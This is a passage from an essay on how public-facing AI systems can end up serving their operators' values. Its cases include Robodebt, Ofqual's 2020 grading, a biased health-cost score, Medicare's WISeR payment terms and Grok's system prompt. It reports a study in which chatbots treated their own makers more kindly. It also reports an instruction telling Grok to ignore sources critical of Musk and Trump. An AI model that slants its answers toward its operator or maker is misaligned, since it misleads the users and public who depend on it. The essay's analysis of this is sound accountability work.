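# Keeping public AI systems from serving their operator's values instead of the public's

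## What it means for public AI to serve its operator's values

Governments and companies now use AI systems to screen welfare claims, rank news, answer citizens' questions and ration care. Every such system contains decisions about whose interests count and how much, and the organisation that runs it often makes those decisions without giving the public a say. A city, for example, might put a chatbot on its benefits website. A resident asks it what to do after the city refuses her housing claim. One version of the chatbot tells her that she can appeal, gives the deadline and links to the form. Another tells her that most refusals turn out to be correct and suggests that she check her documents and apply again. It mentions appeals only to people who ask about them by name. Everything in the second reply may be true, but the second version leads to fewer appeals, which saves the city money,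 and the resident has no way of knowing that the chatbot could have answered differently.

*Infrastructure AI* is an AI system that many people must go through to get a service, a decision or information, and cannot easily avoid. The *operator* is the company or public body that controls how the deployed system behaves. The *developer* trained the underlying model and may be a different organisation. A *vendor* sells the system to a public body and may be reselling another developer's model. For instance, a British government unit built Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to official consultations. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026), Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the government is the operator and OpenAI is the developer.

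It is not always clear who operates a public AI system. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the developer controls the model, the vendor controls the instructions and the surrounding software, and the public institution receives the outputs with no audit trail. The institution may look like the operator even though the vendor does most of the operating. Anyone investigating such a system has to establish which parts of it each party can change.

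### Where the choices sit

To build a scoring model, developers pick an outcome to predict, such as "this claim later turned out to contain an overpayment", and give a program thousands of old files along with what happened in each. The program calculates how strongly each recorded fact is associated with that outcome, then uses those associations to give each new file a score, often a probability. Somebody then sets a threshold above which an investigator opens the file. Setting the threshold means weighing the harm of one kind of mistake against the harm of another. An office that investigates every claim with a probability above 20 per cent accepts, at the margin, four honest claimants for each overpaid one, so it acts as though investigating an honest person did a quarter as much harm as missing an overpayment. Statistics can't be used to determine whether a quarter is the right figure,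 because choosing it is a *value choice*, a design decision that trades one person's or group's interests against another's.

A chatbot is built on a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage with plausible words. The developer then tunes the model, typically by training it toward answers that human raters prefer. Tuning sometimes also follows a written behaviour specification, such as the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The operator adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message, and may connect the model to documents and databases. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) treat these as layers that change at different speeds, with the body of text changing slowly, the tuning faster, and the system prompt whenever the operator likes.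 They also note that most platforms instruct their models to conceal the system prompt, so users can seldom inspect the layer that the operator can change most easily.

A small pilot by Mushkani shows that a few lines of prompt text, which in many offices nobody reviews, can change a system's recommendations about as much as a change of policy would. One model judged 50 short cases about the use of streets and public space, choosing between priority for vehicles, priority for walking, cycling and transit, or a compromise. With a prompt from a single author, it chose compromise in 24 per cent of cases. With prompts from a collection that community groups had helped to write, the same model chose compromise in 48 to 52 per cent of the same cases. The pilot covers only one model and one kind of question, and does not establish which share of compromises is correct. Mushkani also advocates community-written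 prompts.

### A working test for value capture

*Value capture*, as a working definition with no statute behind it, occurs when three things are true of a value choice at once:

1. The choice favours the operator's interest or opinion.
2. The people it affects did not authorise it, whether directly, through law or through a decision-maker who answers to them.
3. Those people cannot readily see the choice, contest it or leave.

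The second version of the city chatbot meets all three conditions. If the council had debated the wording in open session and voted for it, the second condition would be in doubt, though the wording might still be bad or unlawful on other grounds. If a tenants' association could read the system prompt and force a review, the third would fail. Of the three things in that last condition, seeing the choice comes first, because people have to notice a choice before they can appeal against it or walk away from it.

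The condition about authority partly draws on Abiri (2026). *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* separates two questions that are often conflated. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely. Legitimacy concerns what right somebody had to set those objectives, and whether the people living under them accept that right. A system can do well on the first and badly on the second. Abiri uses legitimacy in a sociological sense, to mean what people believe. The working test departs from that account because a public may accept a rule that nobody had the authority to make, or resent one that its parliament properly passed.

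The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how hard the authority condition can be to apply. Between 2013 and 2019 the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. *Value-Based Governance* (de Graaf, 2025) recounts that the system mislabelled more than 26,000 parents, disproportionately people of immigrant background, and that officials who checked the algorithm's selections by hand rarely corrected them. Yet much of this rested on a strict anti-fraud law that made the whole benefit repayable after any mistake and had no hardship clause. When a team leader in the tax authority sought legal advice about the painful cases, the lawyers answered that everything complied with the law, and the highest administrative court almost always ruled against the parents. Whether this was capture depends on which choice is being judged. Parliament had authorised harsh recovery, but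 it had not voted for a selection method that fell hardest on immigrant families, and parents could neither see that method nor effectively appeal against it. Authority has to cover the particular choice, and a general mandate to fight fraud does not authorise everything a system does for that purpose.

### Steering, incentive and neglect

An operator can cause capture through deliberate steering, in which someone intentionally builds a slant into the system. For example, xAI's head of engineering said that staff had changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, to exclude sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

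Probably more often, a commercial or budgetary incentive leads a system to serve its operator without anyone ordering it. Australia's Robodebt programme aimed to recover 1.7 billion Australian dollars in welfare overpayments over five years. It compared benefit records with tax returns and, for many people, spread a year's earnings evenly across the year. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have been earning while on benefits. The government ignored evidence of illegality for several years, a court ruled the programme unlawful, and the state had to start paying back more than a billion dollars to over 400,000 people. De Graaf attributes this outcome to an overriding concern with savings. Companies face a similar incentive to raise revenue. OpenAI's chief executive had described advertising as a last resort, but in January 2026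 the company announced personalised advertisements. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, offers this reversal as a reason not to rely on voluntary principles.

Capture can also happen through neglect, when a default that nobody chose goes into service and stays there. Mushkani observes that prompt templates often pass informally between teams, contractors and vendors, and that once one becomes the default, people mistake its assumptions for properties of the model or of the question itself. The same thing happens without AI. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Dutch government introduced a dashboard to guide its lockdown policy. It displayed infections, hospital admissions and intensive-care beds, but not unemployment, mental health or lost learning. De Graaf calls that omission a moral choice, though the dashboard's designers may not have seen it as one. Neglect amounts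 to capture only when the default suits the operator. One example is a city chatbot that never mentions appeals because nobody thought to include them. The oversight saves the city money, and the city has little reason to look for it.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell these routes apart. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies, and found that the models of four companies were kinder to their own maker than the comparison with other companies' models would predict. The experiment could not show why. A company might have trained for this effect, or produced it incidentally, for example by training on text from its own employees. A model might also have developed the tendency without anyone intending it, which for oversight purposes looks much like neglect, because the company still released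 the model. Motive matters for blame and perhaps for the remedy, but it is not part of the working test because a resident who never hears about her appeal loses the same thing in each case.

### What value capture is not

An ordinary error isn't made or kept to benefit the operator. If the chatbot gives appeal deadlines that are sometimes too early and sometimes too late, the city has a faulty product and every reason to fix it. The error becomes capture if the deadlines are always too early and the city leaves them that way after complaints because correcting them would bring in more appeals.

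Statistical bias is also different from capture by the operator. Murray-Rust and colleagues point out that bias means deviation from a standard, which usually goes unstated. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI in which 82 per cent gave no working definition of it. A scoring model may predict its target with equal accuracy for every group and still be captured, if the operator chose the target to serve its own interests. Serious bias can also arise without clearly serving anyone's interests. When the builders of C4, a widely used collection of web text, tried to filter out harmful material, they also removed text in African-American English.

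*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) uses the term differently, for cases where a person or group with rich or still-forming values adopts a simplified outside version, often a metric, and lets it dominate their reasoning. Its opening example is a couple who skip the opera on holiday because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. Here the captured party's own values change, whereas under the working test the resident's values stay the same and the system does not serve them. The first kind of capture can lead to the second. Nguyen's account also covers groups, so it would apply to a benefits agency that begins by caring about correct payments and ends by caring about the sum recovered. Such an agency will tend to buy and tune systems that impose the narrower aim on everybody else.

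### Why infrastructure raises the stakes

A bad default is mostly a nuisance in a product people can stop using, but it matters more in a benefits office, because claimants have no other office to go to. Abiri even argues that AI systems already govern, since they rank speech, filter applicants and sort claims. Abiri also borrows the philosopher Seth Lazar's idea that such systems help determine what people may know and have, and which options are open to them.

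Bias also has different effects at scale. Five hundred caseworkers have different prejudices, which partly cancel out, and a claimant who meets a harsh official may find a milder one on review. A single model applies the same bias to every file. Finke and Casper make this point about chatbots, whose biases repeat identically across hundreds of millions of instances. When several agencies build on one developer's model, a second opinion from another agency may not be independent, which is partly why buying such a system amounts to making policy.

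Even institutions can find that they can no longer quickly stop using an AI system. In early 2026, the US government banned Anthropic's Claude across its agencies after a dispute over military uses. Abiri reports that the military still used it during the strikes on Iran because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly. If a defence department cannot drop a model at short notice, a municipal housing office probably cannot either.

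### Whose values, if the public disagrees

A public AI system that should not serve its operator's values needs some other standard to serve. *Public Value and Public Administration* (Bryson, Crosby and Bloomberg, 2015) compares two bodies of work that offer one. In *Creating Public Value* (1995), Mark Moore argues that managers should align three things: the mandates and political support that authorise their work, the capacity to carry it out, and a result that benefits the public at reasonable cost. Barry Bozeman defines public values as a whole society's points of consensus on what citizens are entitled to, what they owe one another and the state, and which principles governments should follow. Managers can use Moore's scheme to judge a particular service, and outsiders can check that service against the values Bozeman describes.

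Both Moore and Bozeman have critics. R.A.W. Rhodes and John Wanna argue that Moore trusts public managers too much and plays down the role of elected politicians. Lawrence Jacobs thinks Bozeman badly underestimates how far Americans disagree and how much the affluent and the organised influence what passes for consensus. Survey figures seem to support Bozeman only on abstract values. In a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, which John Nelson describes in *What Do We Want From AI?* in Issues in Science and Technology, over 90 per cent supported freedom of speech, equal access to civil rights and physical safety, and over 80 per cent supported privacy and access to health care. Nelson concedes that fairness wins universal support only as an abstract idea, and that people argue fiercely over what it requires in a given case. Such general agreement gives little help to someone setting a threshold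 for fraud checks, because voters want the money to reach those entitled to it and also want cheats caught, and any change to the threshold serves one of these aims better and the other worse.

For this reason it is safer to define *public values* by how a community arrives at them, as the aims and limits it has settled through law, accountable decisions or fair deliberation. *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (de Fine Licht, 2025) similarly argues that some conflicting values have no common measure and that procedural justice should guide how such conflicts are handled. People will still disagree, and some of the disagreement will shift to the procedure, including who took part and who set the agenda, but democracies have experience with those disputes.

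### The objection from neutrality

No AI system is neutral, since somebody's values must go into it, but that doesn't make the effort pointless. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that the political centre is itself a position, that declining to answer favours whichever side is already stronger, and that the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values such as tolerance. There are also technical obstacles, because training data and human raters have leanings and a model that is balanced on average can still tilt in a single answer. Fisher and colleagues conclude that neutrality comes in degrees and that developers should approximate it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes one approximation, under which a good answer to a divisive question wins high and roughly equal approval from the opposed groups. Developers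 can measure this, which is an advantage, but the standard is still a value choice, since an answer may please both groups by leaving out what neither wants to hear.

The second half of the objection is that a private company should be as free to express opinions through its chatbot as a newspaper is to print them. American law gives this some support. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own vision of ideological balance. The majority opinion, in a passage that Reason quotes, likened curating feeds to the work of traditional publishers and editors. A lower court had said that content moderation is "not speech" at all.

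The best reply is to ask who had the authority to make the system's choices, whether they disclosed them, and whether people can go elsewhere, rather than whether the system is neutral. A newspaper does well by these criteria because its readers know roughly where it stands, can buy another, and don't need its permission to collect a pension. The city chatbot does badly, and a benefits office, unlike a newspaper, is not a private speaker.

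The reply is weaker for cases in between, and the general-purpose chatbot is the hardest of these. Users can switch to a competitor in a minute, but they do not leave over favouritism they cannot perceive, and what Finke and Casper measured showed up only in a statistical comparison across thousands of answers. Disclosure is a limited remedy. Anthropic published its 79-page constitution for Claude, and Abiri, who praises the document, argues that transparency is not democratic authorisation, because publishing rules does not make the people who wrote them accountable to the people who live under them.

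Authority is the most troublesome of the three. A government that can authorise the values of every widely used system can also install its own, and the ruling in *Moody* guards against something close to that. It is also unclear which public should do the authorising. Abiri notes that Claude operates in dozens of countries on values that a team in San Francisco chose, and that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles for such a model. Abiri wants public institutions to do this but admits that their form is unsettled. The public served by a city's benefits chatbot, however, is easy to identify and already has a council to represent it.

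## Finding the value choices inside a decision system

Before a council can authorise the values in its benefits system, it needs a list of them, which vendors rarely provide. The value choices are scattered across training files, settings pages, letter templates and payment schedules, and different people usually made them at different times.

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) identifies five design decisions through which public bodies set policy, often without noticing: what the system optimises, which variable it predicts, which type of model it uses, which data it learns from, and how staff work with its output. A practical inventory lists the decision threshold separately and adds the rules for cases that don't fit and the vendor's payment terms. For each choice, the investigator records a question, the document containing the answer, and the person or body that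 should have decided. Starting from one refusal letter and working backwards is usually easiest: the investigator asks who could have overruled the result, what score triggered it, and what the builders trained the model to predict.

Some of the documents will not exist. Mulligan and Bamberger describe a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 US states. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and details of its development, and most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve. A blank line in the inventory is therefore a finding, because the agency can't show that anybody with authority made the choice. Agencies may also reply that these choices are matters of internal management. The US Internal Revenue Service has called its predictive modelling "internal enforcement policy"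 and said it needs no public comment.

### The objective

The objective is whatever the operator counts as success, and it helps to ask whose losses that definition leaves out. The answer is usually in a ministerial direction, a business case or a request for proposals. An elected decision-maker should have settled the objective of any system with wide effects. It also matters who drafted the document, because, as *AI and Procurement* (Sloane, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) points out, vendors and consultants sometimes frame an agency's need or create the perception of one.

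When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its A-level exams, whose grades decide university places. The education secretary directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the national spread of grades as close as possible to that of earlier years. Teachers predicted a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual did not use the predictions. Instead, it calculated a spread of grades for each school from the school's results over the previous three years, adjusted it for how the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned grades by rank. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade had little chance of getting it.

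According to Ofqual's own figures, the model achieved its objective. Teachers' predictions would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter to about 38 per cent, and the model held it below 28 per cent by lowering about 39 per cent of the predictions. Four days after results day, the government gave way and let pupils have the grades their teachers had predicted where those were higher.

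The aim was fairness between one year's pupils and the next. It had reasonable authority, because a minister had set it in writing and Ofqual had consulted the public on its approach. But nobody had publicly set a limit on how many pupils could receive the wrong grade to achieve it, so that trade-off lacked the same authority.

### The label or proxy

A scoring model often learns to predict a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what its builders care about. The investigator can find the predicted quantity, called the label, in the vendor's training specification or data dictionary, and should ask what it measures and whose situation it understates. The body accountable for the outcome should choose the label, after advice from specialists and from people the system will sort.

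*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made this problem famous. US hospitals used a commercial score to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The manufacturer had trained the score to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year. Costs are easy to find in insurance records and are generally higher for sicker people. But at the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients at the hospital in the study cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients because they received less care, so they were scored as if they were healthier. The score did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

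Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients at the score that triggered automatic enrolment. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase came from the simulated swap, though people often quote the figures as though a better model had produced them. In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained the model on different labels. The Black share of the top 3 per cent was 14.1 per cent when the label was total cost and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The retraining results are a better guide to what a purchaser could have obtained by changing only the label in the specification.

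The evidence is strong because the researchers had scores and medical records for nearly 50,000 patients, and the manufacturer found the same pattern in its own national data on 3.7 million. There was no evidence that anyone intended the result. A count of illnesses is also a proxy, and it ignores how severe each illness is, so replacing the label with it is still a value choice, though a better one.

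### The training data

Training data determine what a system treats as normal, and therefore whose ordinary behaviour it will treat as odd. A dataset description should state whose lives the data cover. A local validation study should then test the system on the population it will be used to judge, to show whose ordinary behaviour it misreads. The agency should decide whether the data are good enough after hearing from groups that the records barely cover. Local validation is easy to skip. Wisconsin used the COMPAS risk score in sentencing before anyone had validated it on people from Wisconsin.

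Mulligan and Bamberger give an example from the US food-stamp programme. The Department of Agriculture, which runs it, monitored benefit-card purchases for signs of fraud by shopkeepers. In 2002 it disqualified several groceries that served mostly Muslim East African communities, citing large purchases made minutes apart, totals in even dollars, and households that spent unusually large sums several times a month. The reporter Florangela Davila found ordinary explanations. Women from these communities often shopped in groups of two or three. Many lacked transport, so they bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat for as much as $150, and they ordered meat by the dollar rather than the pound.

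We know the department's reasons from its letters. The innocent explanation comes from Davila's reporting and doesn't prove that no shop ever cheated. But it shows that a single model for all shops treated one community's habits as evidence of crime, and that using one model or several was a policy decision. The type of model belongs on the same line of the inventory because it also brings in assumptions. PredPol, a system that dozens of US police forces bought, used mathematics from the study of earthquake aftershocks, although crimes don't necessarily spread the way aftershocks do and victims don't report every crime.

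### The threshold

An investigator should ask how many people the system will wrongly flag, and how many it will miss, at the chosen threshold and at several others. The configuration file shows the threshold, and an evaluation report should contain the error counts. If the vendor has produced counts for only one threshold, the agency had no alternatives to compare. An accountable official should pick the threshold and publish the reason, including which errors should be equal across groups, since measures of fairness can conflict.

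Amazon's face-matching product, Rekognition, shows what happens when users keep a default setting. The software scores how similar two faces are and reports pairs that score above a threshold, which Amazon had set at 80 per cent by default. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union used that default to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5 per cent, and a disproportionate number of them were Black or Latino. Amazon's documentation recommended a threshold of at least 99 per cent for many police uses, and suggested 80 per cent for an app that finds similar-looking relatives in family photographs.

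The test shows what the default does, but not how many police forces kept it or what officers did with the matches. The default still belongs in the inventory because a police force could have started using the system with a setting suited to holiday photos without anyone in the force, or in the government above it, choosing that setting.

### The exception rules

Every system has to handle cases where people's records are missing, late or unusual. The rules for those cases determine who has to prove what, and who loses if nobody can. They appear in business rules, letter templates and legal advice. Because they often change people's legal rights, either the legislature or an agency using powers the legislature gave it should have made them.

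In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that spread a person's yearly earnings evenly across the year, averaging was an exception rule. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies by hand and could ask employers for payslips. Under the new scheme, the government wrote to the recipient, who had to explain the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If the recipient did not reply or could not find the evidence, the system used the average and raised a debt. The government had made recipients responsible for finding the information it lacked, although they were often poor and had often changed address.

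The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law. It also found that the proposal put to Cabinet did not mention averaging or any need to change the law. The commission heard witnesses under oath, so its findings are much better supported than allegations, although some of the people it criticised reject its conclusions about them.

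Exceptions can also benefit people who don't need the help. In the 2020 grading, Ofqual kept teachers' more generous predictions for classes of five or fewer, because statistical methods are unreliable with small numbers, and gave them partial weight in classes of up to about 15. This was technically sensible, but private schools teach more small classes, and the share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points on the previous year, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

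### The human override

When a person makes the final decision, as operators often point out in response to criticism of a system, it matters how difficult or risky it is for that person to disagree with the system. Staff targets, disciplinary rules, override logs and the time allowed for each case will show this better than the policy manual. Mulligan and Bamberger note that some jurisdictions require judges to justify on the record any departure from a risk score, which makes agreeing easier and leaves a judge open to blame if someone released against the score later commits a crime. The public body, together with the profession whose judgement is involved, should decide how much freedom staff have.

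This point is in dispute in the litigation over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued. They allege that the insurer used the tool to override doctors and cut off care, that managers expected staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, and that employees who deviated risked discipline. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide and that physicians decide under Medicare's criteria.

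In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, holding that Medicare law displaced them, but let the contract claims proceed, partly because the insurer had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true. The complaint's most quoted figure, an error rate of 90 per cent, comes from denials that patients appealed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Those are likely to be unusually strong cases, so the figure is weak evidence about the other denials.

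A US Senate subcommittee provided firmer but less direct evidence in 2024. Using the insurer's own records, it reported that UnitedHealthcare had refused 10.9 per cent of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. These figures do not show that nH Predict caused the rise. The override logs and staff targets could show whether it did, and a regulator could ask for both before such a tool goes into use.

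### What the vendor earns

If a contract pays more for one answer than for another, the vendor has a reason to make every other choice in the system favor the better-paid answer. The payment schedule shows which answer that is. Whoever approves the budget should settle the payment terms in public, because they are as much policy as any eligibility rule.

The current example is WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a pilot in traditional Medicare, where doctors have rarely needed permission before treating a patient. Since January 1, 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have had to request approval in advance if they want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain services, including steroid injections for back pain. Six companies review the requests with the help of AI. A doctor who doesn't ask can still treat the patient, but one of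 the companies then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out what a company earns for each refusal that stands:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on that service in that area. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare's existing contractors already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, so companies earn nothing for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 per cent, depending on the company's score. If the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 10 per cent, a refusal earns $225 for a company with a good score and $202.50 for one with the worst score, while an approval earns either company nothing. By contrast, the contractors that ordinarily process Medicare claims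 recover the cost of their reviews whatever they decide, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

The programme's defenders have a serious argument. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026), which is otherwise hostile to WISeR, acknowledges that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to order too many. Leaving that system alone would therefore also have favoured somebody's financial interest. CMS has cited an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of US health spending. Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington state, adds in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that prior authorisation can protect patients when reviewers do it well.

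CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* also lists safeguards built into the model. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician. The company pays for each new review but can collect only one payment per patient and service, which it loses if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS can audit companies, withhold their pay or remove them. According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS concludes from these safeguards that companies profit from getting a decision right the first time, not from refusing.

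That conclusion holds only for refusals that doctors contest. If the doctor gives up, the refusal stands and the company keeps its fee, whether or not the refusal was right. Medicare's formal appeal rights also begin only after the doctor has provided the refused treatment anyway, submitted the claim and had it denied. If the doctor won't take that financial risk, the patient has no denied claim to appeal. The quality score gives limited protection because it affects at most a tenth of the fee.

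The pilot's exemption rule has a related weakness. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and win approval for 90 per cent of them can skip the reviews. Companies may lower the 90 per cent threshold but not raise it. They have little financial reason to lower it, because they can't earn a payment on a request from an exempt doctor.

Early evidence shows that the pilot had a disorderly start. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. EFF found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS expects a decision within three. In letters released later, CMS challenged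 four of the six companies over backlogs, missing decision letters and, in Virtix's case, patterns of denial. The office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat who has criticized the pilot, published figures from the University of Washington's medical system, where approvals that had taken one to three days were taking 15 to 20.

These records don't prove that the payment terms caused wrongful refusals. Some refused requests lacked paperwork and may have succeeded later, and traditional Medicare had little earlier experience with advance review for comparison. Haste explains some of the trouble. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready, which suggests that it wasn't set on refusing requests.

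The best evidence on outcomes so far comes from comparing the six states with the rest of the country. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), patients in the pilot states received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Their figures also include patients whose doctors never asked for authorization. In those cases the vendor earns nothing but Medicare saves the whole price, so a burdensome process can serve the operator without serving the vendor. The total sums may be small for now. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expected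 a modest effect in the first year, because one product, skin substitutes for wounds, dominates the spending and rising prices drive most of its growth.

It is also unclear who authorised these terms. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS had effectively transferred decisions about some claims to private companies and should have submitted the founding document to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding, but that bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that has kept the pilot running expires on December 11. WISeR meets the first condition for value capture, because the terms favour the operator, and whether it meets the second is disputed. On the third, doctors who persist can contest a refusal, but patients whose doctors give up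 mostly can't, and the public knows little about the AI. Independent clinicians could resolve much of this by re-reviewing a random sample of refusals, as long as it includes ones nobody challenged.

### The inventory on one page

| Choice | Question to ask | Document that answers it | Who should decide | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What counts as success, and whose losses are left out? | Ministerial direction, business case, request for proposals | Elected decision-maker | A savings target with no limit on wrongful decisions |
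| Label or proxy | What does the recorded number measure, and whose situation does it understate? | Training specification, data dictionary | Public body, with specialists and affected people | The label is a cost, an arrest or an earlier refusal |
| Training data | Whose ordinary behaviour will look odd? | Dataset description, local validation study | Public body, after hearing from groups the data barely cover | No test on the local population |
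| Threshold | How many people will it wrongly flag or miss at each setting? | Configuration file, error counts at several settings | Named official, with published reasons | The vendor's default |
| Exception rules | Who must prove what when data are missing? | Business rules, letter templates, legal advice | Legislature, or an agency within its legal powers | Silence counts against the person |
| Human override | What does it cost staff to disagree? | Staff targets, override logs, time per case | Public body, with the relevant profession | Targets for agreeing with the system |
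| Vendor's pay | Which answer earns more? | Contract, payment schedule | Whoever approves the budget, in public | Only one answer pays |

Robodebt would have failed this inventory before its launch. An investigator would have found a savings target listed under the objective, but no limit on false debts. The proxy for fortnightly earnings was a year's income divided by 26, which is inaccurate for anyone with irregular work, and people who move on and off benefits tend to have irregular work. Officials could easily have measured the damage by taking old files in which staff had already collected payslips, recalculating those cases by averaging, and counting the false debts.

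The line for exception rules would have stopped the scheme. There, the department would have had to record the legal advice, which in 2014 was that averaging did not fit the law. It would also have had to record who made the decision, and Cabinet had approved a proposal that left averaging out. But the government already held the legal advice, so an inventory that stayed in the department's files might have changed nothing. A published inventory would have shown the averaging rule to Parliament, and to the legal aid lawyers who eventually brought the test case, before the first letters went out.

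## Documented slant in chatbots and feeds

People who ask a chatbot about an election or scroll through a news feed aren't told if the operator has tilted what they see, and they may never suspect it. A tilt that consistently favours one side of a contested question is a *slant*. Much of the public evidence concerns two products controlled by Elon Musk: Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, and the feed of the social network X. Outsiders have read some of the instructions that changed Grok's answers, but nobody has measured how those answers affected the people who read them. Researchers ran a careful experiment on thousands of users of X's feed, but it can't show what the company intended.

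### Where a slant can enter

A chatbot can pick up a slant from its training text, the ratings used to tune it, its system prompt, the sources it searches, or the filters around it. Training text is the slowest of these to change because the developer has to retrain the model, which can take months. Leaving out some newspapers or giving others more weight changes which claims the model treats as plausible, but the effect on any one answer is hard to predict.

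Developers can use ratings to change a model more quickly, because another round of tuning on an existing model takes only days or weeks. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 18 language models vote in a simulated US presidential election and found that they preferred the Democratic nominee. When the models answered questions about the candidates' policies, this lean was stronger in versions tuned to follow instructions than in untuned versions. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a lean that came from the training text, possibly without any developer intending it.

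An operator can rewrite the system prompt in minutes. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, says that a new prompt changes a chatbot's behaviour without a full update. The operator can change retrieval about as quickly. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the operator can choose which sites the search covers or tell the model which ones to distrust. Filters are separate programs that block a question or replace a draft answer. Because they don't change the model itself, someone who tests it through the developer's programming interface (API) may never encounter a filter that applies to every user of the public app.

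A feed has fewer parts. The platform's software estimates how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it or share it, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a news report has an 8 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply, while an activist's post has chances of 5 and 2 per cent. If a reply counts the same as a like, the report scores 0.085 and the post scores 0.07, so the report ranks higher. If a reply counts ten times as much, the post ranks higher, with 0.25 to the report's 0.13. An engineer can make that change by editing one number, and it will help whichever political side provokes more replies, whether or not the engineer intended it to.

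### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's public system prompt to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI and had made it without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk had played no part.

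On this account, somebody steered Grok deliberately, but the company had not decided to. Babuschkin also said the episode showed the value of open prompts. It did, because users caught within days something they could hardly have proved from the answers alone. But if the account is accurate, one person could change what Grok told everybody about the company's owner without a colleague's approval.

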